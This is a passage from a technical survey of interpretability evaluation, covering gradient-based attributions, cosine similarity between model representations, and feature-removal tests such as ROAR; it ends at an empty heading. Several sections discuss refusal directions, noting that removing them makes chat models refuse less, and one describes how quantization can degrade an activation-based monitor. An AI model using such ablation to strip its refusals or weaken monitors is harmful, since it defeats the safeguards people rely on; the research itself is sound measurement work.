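Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a network with a penalty on the difference between its explanation and its gradient. When the network works directly on the input features, the penalty is the length of ∇s(x) − φ(x), where ∇s(x) is the network's true gradient and φ(x) holds the coefficients it presents as its explanation. On datasets about criminal reoffending and breast cancer, explanations generally became more stable and predictions less accurate as the penalty grew, although accuracy often rose at first. The penalty changes the model as well as the explanation, because it pushes the network to behave like a linear function around each input.

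Research on the internals of neural networks has measured how well gradients agree with measured effects. In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and records how much the output changes. Repeating this for each component produces an explanation that lists their effects. Attribution patching estimates the same list by multiplying each component's gradient by the change in its activations, so a single backward pass covers every component.

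The agreement ranges from almost perfect to none:

- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two lists for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 for the model GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, studied GPT-2 Large on sentences in which it must work out which of two people receives something. For the outputs of the MLP layers (the blocks that process each word position separately), the correlation was 0.006. A modified backward pass, which replaces the derivatives with other coefficients, raised it to 0.956.
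- *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the gradient estimates accounted for 27% of the variance in the measured effects and made them look about twice as large as they were. Even so, as the title says, the method did better than an established one at finding the relevant parts of a network.

If we graded explanations of the two robot models by their agreement with gradients, a list of true patching effects would score very well for GR00T N1.7 and very poorly for π0.5. The difference would come entirely from using gradients as the standard.

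### Where gradients mislead

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces these errors to curvature. If a change δ moves a component's activations from h to h + δ, the output changes by approximately

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H is the table of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only g·δ, so it fails when the other term is large. On the same kind of two-person sentences, the paper's theory predicts large errors for a model called Pythia-410M and small ones for GPT-2. Its GPT-2 tests cover attention heads and single neurons, not whole MLP outputs, which presumably explains why Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found such poor agreement in a model of the same family.

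Saturation is an extreme case of curvature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, such as min(x, 1). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Classifiers saturate too. The derivative of a two-class probability p with respect to the gap between the logits is p(1 − p), so gradients of the probability are close to zero for the most confident predictions.

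Gradients can also change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two features, a and b, whose value is 16 at (20, 11.9) and 16.1 at (20, 12.1). The gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. b therefore appears irrelevant at the first point, although raising it to 15.9 would raise the output to 18. Averaging gradients over many noisy copies of the input reduces this problem. On MNIST, it cut the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, compared with 0.51 for the explanation optimised for that test. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods often got even the sign of a pixel's effect wrong in Inception V3, a deep image classifier.

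On a removal test, a model's own gradients can score worse than less noisy gradients from a different model. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained four versions of an image classifier and used each one's gradients to choose pixels that could be removed with little effect on the standard version. Gradients from two versions trained to be smoother worked better for this than the standard version's own gradients. A good score on a removal test therefore does not establish that an explanation came from the model being tested.

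*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tests gradients on images made of two blocks, one containing a digit and the other an uninformative pattern. The gradients of ordinary networks put more weight on the uninformative block than those of adversarially trained networks did. When the digit always appeared in the top block, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the digit. Whether gradients highlight the useful region therefore depends on the data and the training.

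Using gradients to grade explanations is also circular when the explanations come from gradients. The plain gradient gets a perfect correlation on any model, however saturated or noisy, because it is compared with itself. Infidelity has the same problem when the perturbations are small. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest infidelity of any explanation if the test changes one feature at a time and the changes shrink towards zero.

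This standard can also give a correct explanation the worst possible score. Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts the capital from two investments as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10). For investments of $100,000 and $1,000, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000. Both are exact, but their correlation is −1 because the gradient measures the return on an extra dollar in each investment, while the contributions measure how much of the capital came from each.

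### Comparing the gradients of two models

Researchers usually compare two models' explanations to find out whether the models respond to the same features. Yeh and colleagues compared explanations of ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, with explanations of the same network with its final layer randomised. The average rank correlation between the gradients was 0.17, but it rose to 0.57 when they took absolute values first. A researcher could therefore describe the same two networks as nearly unrelated or moderately similar, depending on whether they kept the signs.

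Studies of networks that differ only in their random starting weights also find imperfect agreement, but they interpret it in opposite ways. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares explanations across ten copies of the language model BERT, using rank correlation and the overlap between the top 25% of words. Its own explanation method, which tracks how information mixes between words, agreed across copies better than gradients did. The paper counts this in the method's favour, on the grounds that copies with nearly the same predictions should have matching explanations.

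*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) treats such differences as a sign that the models reach their predictions by different processes. It compares gradients between networks trained with different random seeds, or on training sets that differ by one example. It also proves that for any two-class model one can build another that predicts the same labels but has arbitrarily different gradients, except in an arbitrarily small region around the decision boundary. If the copies of BERT do work differently inside, a method that gives them all the same explanation fails to show the difference, so agreement between explanations cannot settle which interpretation is right.

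*On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024) applies such comparisons to distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". It computes gradient-based features for a student and for a base model trained on the data alone, then compares the two sets of features using distance correlation, which detects both linear and nonlinear dependence. A variant subtracts the influence of a third set of features, which helps isolate what the student learned from its teacher.

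*Good Teachers Explain* (2024) cites earlier evidence that a student network's heatmaps resemble its teacher's more than an independently trained network's do. It finds that the resemblance becomes much stronger if training also rewards similar explanations. Similar heatmaps then show that the reward worked, and are no longer independent evidence that the student reasons like its teacher.

### Identical outputs, unrelated gradients

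There is a more basic problem with comparing the gradients of two classifiers. A classifier turns its logits zᵢ into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret add the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, the new gradient can point in any direction.

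For example, suppose model A has the logits z₁ = 3x₁ and z₂ = 0. Adding g = 3x₂ − 3x₁ to both gives model B, with z₁ = 3x₂ and z₂ = 3x₂ − 3x₁. The difference between the logits is 3x₁ in both models, so their probabilities are identical and x₂ affects neither. At the input (1, 1), where class 1 has a probability of 0.95, the gradients are:

| Gradient of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| logit of class 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
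| log-probability of class 1 | (0.14, 0) | (0.14, 0) |
| logit of class 1 minus logit of class 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

The two logit gradients are at right angles, and the one for model B attributes everything to a feature that has no effect on the prediction. The gradients in the other rows are the same for both models because g cancels. For the same reason, both models have the same gradients of probabilities and of the usual training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct class.

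Removal scores computed on a single logit have the same problem. Setting x₂ to zero leaves the logit of class 1 unchanged in model A but lowers it by 3 in model B. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the effect of removing pixels by the change in probability or accuracy.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could therefore produce models with the same output probabilities but very different logit gradients. The same is true of a student trained to match its teacher's probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) produces the effect deliberately by altering VGG19, an image classifier. After the change, heatmaps based on logits tended to highlight the upper left corner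 regardless of the image, while heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that gradient-based methods locate the relevant region better when they explain logits than when they explain probabilities, possibly in part because probabilities saturate. The difference between two logits seems the best choice for comparing classifiers, since g doesn't affect it and it doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident.

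None of these choices helps if the outputs are only approximately equal. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to a model's loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. So two models can agree to three decimal places on every input and still have very different gradients.

### The case for gradients

One can reply that none of these gradients is incorrect. The derivative of an output describes exactly how that output responds to very small changes, and model B's first logit does depend on x₂. The errors come from using the derivative to answer another question, such as which features produced the prediction.

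Gradients also need fewer arbitrary choices than most explanations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions have meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline, the path from baseline to input, and the distribution of perturbations. A plain gradient needs none of these. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two equivalent networks, one that takes pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and one that takes them scaled from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different attributions for each. A gradient still requires choosing which output to differentiate and which units to use for the inputs. Measuring a feature in kilometres instead of metres, for example, multiplies its gradient by a thousand.

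The gradient is the right standard for claims about small changes, such as which pixels an attacker should alter slightly to change a classification, or which of two investments should get the next dollar. If an explanation is supposed to describe the effect of deleting a word or covering part of an image, one has to make that change and measure the result.

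## When does cosine similarity show that two models share features?

To find out whether two models represent the same things internally, researchers take a vector from inside each model and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length has no effect, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine of 1. Vectors with a cosine close to 1 can still be several degrees apart. A cosine of 0.996 corresponds to an angle of about 5 degrees, and 0.965 to about 15 degrees.

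In work on internal features, the vectors are usually of three kinds:

- Activations. A researcher runs both models on the same input and compares the activations of corresponding layers.
- Learned directions. Each model yields a vector that stands for a feature, such as the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the researcher compares the two vectors.
- Activity and labels. The researcher lists how strongly one neuron or feature responds to each of many inputs, lists which inputs contain a concept such as "dog", and takes the cosine between the lists. If a feature in each model matches "dog" well, both models have a dog feature.

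### Do the coordinates match?

Cosine similarity between two models' activations or directions is meaningful only if each position in the vector means the same thing in both models. Suppose one network represents a dog as (1, 0) and a cat as (0, 1), and another has the same two neurons in the opposite order. The cosine between their activations is 0 for every dog and cat, although the networks contain the same information. Networks trained from different random starting weights also have mismatched positions. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) compares such pairs on two sets of small photographs. The cosine between the two networks' activations for an image did not correlate positively with how much the networks agreed on which other images were most similar to it.

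Coordinates can be arbitrary even within one model. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that for some linear models the cosines between learned vectors are not unique. For example, a recommender might predict a rating by taking the dot product of a viewer's vector and a film's vector. Two films with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply every film's second coordinate by 10 and divide every viewer's by 10, the predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the two films becomes −0.98.

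A compressed or fine-tuned copy of a model keeps the original's coordinates, so a researcher can compare the two directly. Even then, the method that finds the features may find different ones each time it is run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data from different random starts and paired their features to maximize the average cosine similarity. On Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, only 30% of the features were shared.

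That figure probably understates what the SAEs have in common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that even when individual features don't reappear, the subspace they span can. For example, one SAE might span a plane with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might span the same plane with that pair rotated by 45 degrees. No cosine between the two sets would exceed 0.71.

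Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine and how many pass a test of their effect on the output. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

### The noise floor

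Learned directions are usually estimates from a limited sample. For example, researchers often run a chat model on n harmful requests and n harmless ones, average the activations for each class, and subtract one average from the other. They call the result the refusal direction, because removing it from the activations makes the model refuse less often. A different sample of requests would give a slightly different vector.

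Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates how similar two such estimates should be if nothing differs except the sample. The calculation uses these quantities:

- n is the number of prompts per class.
- d is the number of coordinates in an activation vector.
- δ is the length of the true difference between the class averages.
- σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate within a class.
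- ρ = δ/σ is the separation of the classes relative to their spread.

Split the sample in half and estimate the direction from each half. Each class average now rests on n/2 prompts, so its error variance is 2σ²/n per coordinate, and the difference between two averages has an error variance of 4σ²/n. The halves contain different prompts, so their errors are independent and cancel on average in the dot product, which has an expected value of δ². They do not cancel in the squared length of each estimate, which averages δ² + 4dσ²/n. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives the noise floor:

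expected cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

The formula is a version of a reliability calculation that psychologists have used for over a century. Varshney adds measurements of ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with n = 256 and d = 1,536. At layer 16, ρ was 61.33, so κ = 256 × 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 627 and the floor is 1 / (1 + 4/627) ≈ 0.994. Randomly splitting the prompts gave the same figure to three decimal places. At three earlier layers, where ρ was about 33 or 34, the floor was about 0.98.

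Simulations confirmed that the floor depends only on κ. With d = 4,096, 512 prompts with ρ = 10 and 2,048 prompts with ρ = 5 both give a κ of 12.5, and the floor was 0.76 in both cases. With 512 prompts and ρ = 3, the floor was only 0.22, so two estimates of the same direction would look almost unrelated.

When two directions are estimated from separate samples, sampling noise keeps their expected cosine below 1, and a true difference between them can only lower it further. The "floor" is therefore a ceiling. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses it this way to compare a direction associated with a model's false negatives with one associated with its false positives. It judges their cosine against how well estimates of each direction from two halves of the patients agree, rather than against 1.

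Varshney describes 0.994 as the agreement between two independent runs of the estimator, but strictly it is the agreement between two half-samples of 128 prompts per class. Two separate samples of 256 would each have half the noise variance, which changes the 4 in the formula to a 2 and raises the expected cosine to 0.997. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they split repeated recordings, and *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the standard correction, Spearman–Brown, which replaces a split-half correlation r with 2r/(1 + r). Applied to 0.994, it also gives 0.997.

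### A published cosine of 0.996

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, typically 4 or 8 instead of 16, to make the model cheaper to run. Researchers usually find directions in the full-precision model, but companies often deploy a quantized one, so it matters whether quantization changes the directions. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reported a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a full-precision model and its quantized copy.

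According to Varshney, they did not report the n behind that figure. Their model was Llama-2-7B, with d = 4,096, and nobody had measured its ρ, so Varshney extrapolated from the smaller Qwen model in two ways:

| Prompts per class | Floor if ρ is the same | Floor if the separation per coordinate is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 256 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

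With 100 prompts, a cosine similarity of 0.996 would be well above either floor. With 1,024, it would be equal to or slightly below the similarity between two half-samples from the same unquantized model. Full samples give higher values than these half-sample floors. In the last column, the full-sample value already exceeds 0.996 at 256 prompts.

Varshney concludes that a cosine of 0.996 is evidence of preservation only if it is clearly above the floor. That condition seems necessary but not sufficient. Studies of quantization normally run the same prompts through both models, so the two estimated directions share most of their sampling error, which pushes the cosine above the floor. If the two classes of prompts did not differ at all, each estimated direction would be only sampling error, but two nearly identical models would make nearly the same error and the cosine would still be close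 to 1. A reader therefore also needs to know that the direction separates the classes on new prompts.

### Testing a quantized model against itself

Varshney then tested the Qwen model with a known sample size of 89 prompts per class. Rounding affects some prompts more than others, which adds noise that the full-precision model lacks. This noise would lower the cosine between the estimated and original directions even if the true direction had not moved. To see how much the estimates vary, he randomly split the prompts in half 200 times within each quantized model and measured how closely the two halves' estimates agreed.

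| Precision | Cosine with full-precision direction | Split-half cosine within the quantized model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
| 4 bits | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

Varshney's rule reports a rotation if the cosine is below the split-half value by more than twice that value's standard deviation across splits. At 4 bits the standard deviation was 0.0052, so the threshold was 0.9699, and the cosine, 0.9647, was below it. Extra noise does not explain the result, because the split-half cosine in the full-precision model was 0.9825, only 0.002 higher than at 4 bits. At 8 bits the rule detected no rotation, but Varshney does not call this preservation, because the rule can't detect a shortfall smaller than about 0.01.

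The rule is cautious because it compares estimates from the same prompts with estimates from different prompts, and full samples with half-samples. Both comparisons make a rotation harder to detect, so the 4-bit result is probably sound for this model. However, Varshney simulated the quantization and tested no other model.

Whether the rotation matters in practice is less clear. Varshney also generated 45,000 responses to test whether directions from the full-precision model still control the quantized models. He withheld the exact rates because he had not checked his automatic refusal detector against human judgement. But he reports that removing the direction substantially reduced refusals at every precision tested, which suggests that a direction can rotate detectably and remain useful.

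A monitor can also lose accuracy after quantization even when its direction has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original. Suppose the monitor measures how far each activation lies along the difference between two class averages, and raises an alarm above a fixed threshold. If quantization adds the same vector to every activation, the difference between the averages stays the same, but every score the monitor computes may shift. In artificial data, Varshney found that a large shift of this kind cut a classifier's accuracy from 74% to 55%, even though the classifier still ranked the examples in the same order. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the loss.

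### What an added constant does to concept scores

A constant shift can leave the cosine between two directions unchanged, but it can ruin the cosine between a neuron's activity and a concept label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. On pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, its activity is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The label "pet" gives the same list, while "mammal" gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Now add 1 to the neuron's activity on every picture, making it (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1):

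| Label | Cosine | Cosine after adding 1 | Pearson correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| mammal | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

The neuron distinguishes pets from other animals exactly as well as before, but cosine now prefers "mammal". A neuron that is always somewhat active resembles any label that is nearly always present. Pearson correlation avoids the problem because it is the cosine after subtracting each list's average:

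correlation(a, c) = cos(a − mean of a, c − mean of c)

Adding a constant to a raises its mean by the same constant, so the subtraction removes it.

Oikarinen and colleagues tried this on a network that identifies bird species through named concepts, so the correct label for each neuron was known. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and used AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, to measure how reliably correct pairs scored above incorrect ones. A perfect AUPRC is 100%, and random guessing gives nearly 0%. They report in the text that adding 1 to all activations cut cosine's AUPRC from 99.07% to 0.93%, but in their table it falls from 89.85% to 4.43%. Either way, cosine became useless, while no other metric they tested changed.

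Adding a constant to a neuron's activity doesn't change what the network can compute, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting its biases. Two models could therefore have equally good dog detectors but different cosines with the label "dog" because one model's neurons have a higher average activity.

Comparisons between activation vectors can have a similar problem. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares activations for sounds with activations for written labels. Some labels had high cosines with everything, and such general differences accounted for 88% to 100% of the variation in the scores. Whether the sound and the label matched accounted for at most 9.7%.

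A researcher also needs to know how high the cosine similarity between unrelated representations would be. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) estimates this by shuffling how inputs are paired across the two models, then rescales similarity scores so that any score within the range expected by chance becomes 0. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same shuffle to every layer and repeats the search for the best-matching pair of layers. Repeating the search matters because two twelve-layer models have 144 such pairs, and the highest of 144 scores will look high even if the models have nothing in common.

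### Two sanity checks for neuron explanations

Oikarinen and colleagues also used two simpler checks to compare 18 metrics for neuron explanations. Both checks corrupt a neuron's correct concept labels, and a sound metric should give the corrupted labels a lower score. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates an explanation that is too general.

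They ran the tests on real neurons and probes from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to lower its score in more than 90% of cases in every version. Here are some of the results for real networks, as the percentage of neurons for which the score fell:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% |
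| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 64% | 49% |

Only five metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1-score and intersection over union. The last two measure the overlap between inputs that strongly activate the neuron and inputs that have the label.

Recall's failure matters most in practice because a very common kind of human evaluation measures recall. Researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. "Animal" fits every picture that activates the pet neuron, so it gets a perfect score. The researchers don't show people the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are animals but don't activate the neuron.

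Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. If a concept appears in one input in a thousand, doubling the number of inputs labeled with it changes accuracy by only 0.001, because nearly all inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron. SAE features are often this rare. Sampling can also make a sound metric fail. Pearson correlation failed the extra labels test when half the inputs came from those that activate the neuron most strongly, as is common in work on language models.

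Cosine passed both checks but failed when a constant was added, so passing them is not enough to make a metric valid. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same point and recommend Pearson correlation instead. On neurons with known concepts, Pearson had the best average AUPRC, at 0.88, compared with 0.87 for cosine. Most of those neurons were in final layers, though, and the results may differ for hidden neurons.

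### High cosine, lower accuracy

All of these metrics for neurons concern which inputs activate a neuron and do not test whether the rest of the network uses that neuron. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) gives an example of vectors with high cosine similarity that a model barely uses.

They studied latent visual reasoning, in which a model that answers questions about images first generates a few vectors in place of words. Training pushes these vectors towards an encoding of the relevant part of the image. Researchers have treated a high cosine with that target as a sign of good reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained five variants of one model on the same data and tested them on V*Bench, a set of 191 questions about details in cluttered scenes:

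| Variant | Cosine with target | Accuracy | Change in accuracy when the vectors are set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 points |
| Noise added during training | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 |
| Matching to the target dropped partway | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.1 |
| Two-stage matching | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 |
| Three-stage matching | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 |

Across the five variants, the correlation between cosine and accuracy was −0.94, but the data form two clusters. The two staged variants have high cosines and low accuracy, and the other three have lower cosines and higher accuracy. Within the group of three, accuracy rises with cosine, although it varies by only about two percentage points, or four questions. The −0.94 therefore reflects the difference between staged and unstaged training, and staging could have raised the cosine and lowered the accuracy for separate reasons.

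Zhang and colleagues report a 95% interval of −0.987 to −0.611 for the correlation. They simulated chance variation in each variant's accuracy, so the interval doesn't cover the larger uncertainty about how additional variants would behave. They acknowledge that five variants are too few to determine the size of the effect. The results still refute the assumption that a higher cosine means a better model, because one counterexample is enough. The staged variants also did worse on two other benchmarks.

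Setting the reasoning vectors to zero, adding noise to them or swapping in vectors from another question never changed accuracy by more than about four points. A simple classifier predicted the answer with 49% to 69% accuracy from the state in which the model produces its answer, but with only 33% to 42% accuracy from the reasoning vectors, where guessing would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training improved or harmed the model mainly by changing its shared weights. The cosine measured how closely the reasoning vectors matched their target, but the answer hardly depended on those vectors.

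### When a lower cosine is informative

Cosine similarity can also reveal a difference that accuracy misses. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because they chose the program, they knew what each dimension of the activations meant. They then compressed these models by training a single matrix that maps the activations to fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. They trained the matrix both to produce correct outputs and to keep the layer outputs close to those of the original model.

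One program sorts a list of numbers by computing each number's target position and moving it there. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues looked at the individual dimensions and traced the gap to the target position. The original model uses a separate dimension for each position, so the third of five positions is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The compressed model appeared to use a single dimension whose value encodes the position.

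This comparison avoids several of the problems above because the two models share coordinates and the vectors are exact layer outputs, not directions estimated from a sample. Even so, the cosine showed only that something differed. Identifying the difference required dimensions with known meanings, which ordinary trained models lack. The difference may also be smaller than a cosine of 0.8 suggests, since both models apparently compute a target position and use it to move the number. Two models can have a lower cosine because they represent the same quantity differently, even if their algorithms are otherwise the same.

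A cosine over a whole vector can also be too coarse to detect changes in individual features. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the language model Gemma-2-2B at several precisions on the same text and passed its activations through one fixed SAE. For each feature, he computed the Pearson correlation between its activity in the full-precision model and in the quantized one. He counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. He also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

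| Precision | Average cosine of weights | Change in perplexity | Features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.9999 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 bits | 0.9997 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 bits | 0.9990 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 bits | 0.9956 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 bits | 0.9805 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though 18.7% of the active features fell below the threshold. Cosine similarity was 0.9997 between the full-precision and quantized weights and 0.992 between the models' logits, so neither gave much indication of this loss. At 6 bits, nearly half the features fell below the threshold, and perplexity, measured a second way, improved there too.

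"Damage" is a strong word for the 7-bit result, because every feature that failed to survive still had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9, and Duan describes such features as blurred rather than destroyed. The number of surviving features also depends on the cut-off. In Pythia-70M, a smaller model, 62% of features survived at 6 bits with a cut-off of 0.9, compared with 80% at 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. Rounding may have improved perplexity only because the full-precision Gemma model predicted this text poorly to begin with. Its perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 in the second.

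The layer matters even more than the cut-off. At 6 bits, 99.95% of the features in layer 2 of Pythia-70M survived, compared with 62% in layer 4, so anyone claiming that a quantized model keeps its features has to specify the layer. Duan did not test whether the blurred features change what the model does, which would require amplifying or removing the same feature in both models and comparing their outputs.

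## How much does the result depend on how features are removed?

Removal scores and most correlation scores require altering the input, so the evaluator must choose a removal operator, the rule for taking a feature out. The operator might delete a word or replace it with a mask token, or set a pixel to black or to the image's average colour. The altered input is often unlike the training data, so a drop in the model's output score may come from losing information the model relied on or from the input being unusual.

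### Predictions that training never shaped

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every prediction is compared with the model's output for a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in this training. That output depends largely on the random seed and the training settings. If the model gives "superb" a probability of 0.95, comprehensiveness is 0.45 when the mask token gets 0.5 and 0.05 when it gets 0.9.

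Hase and colleagues don't dispute that, for a given trained model, replacing the word caused the drop. They object that people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from its data, but the size of the drop depends partly on the random seed used in training.

One study compared five removal operators by removing the same random words from each text and measuring accuracy, assuming that a model is more accurate on inputs that are less unusual for it. Replacing words with mask tokens and hiding them from the attention mechanism gave the highest accuracy. Setting a word's vector to zero reduced accuracy by up to 10 points more than using a mask token. Averaging the predictions over plausible substitute words produces the most natural text, but its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best operator. A fluent substitute can be evidence for the wrong label,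 so accuracy probably depends on more than how unusual the input is.

The proposed remedy is to train the model on altered inputs as well. Each training batch includes every text twice, once intact and once with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal operators almost disappeared.

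Comprehensiveness scores changed too. These are the results for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, in percentage points of probability:

| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Training with words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Best of many random word sets | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Local search for the best word set | 72.8 | 47.8 |

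Hase and colleagues suggest that the ordinary models score higher because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the models' confidence to 0 or 1. They warn against preferring a model because it looks "more easily explained" on such scores. For LIME, two versions of one model with nearly the same accuracy differ by 16 points, which is as large as many gaps that papers present as progress. The remedy requires training the model, so it doesn't help anyone assess a model already in use.

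### Removing and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the useful information, but the original network could not use it.

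Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution.
2. Give the top-ranked pixels the average colour, at several levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Train the network again from scratch on the altered images, five times per level.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better explanation method.

One test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were useful. One ranking put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until all 12 useless features (75% of the total) were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

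In ROAR tests on three photograph datasets, input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals) all did worse than a random choice of pixels and no better than an edge detector, which does not use the network. Only the SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad groups of methods clearly beat the random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of attributions over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions over those copies.

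ROAR scores an explanation using a retrained network, which is a different model from the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct explanation names that pixel, but once it is removed, a retrained network can use the other one, so accuracy doesn't fall and the explanation gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. This makes ROAR unsuitable for checking whether an explanation shows what one particular network did.

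### What the holes give away

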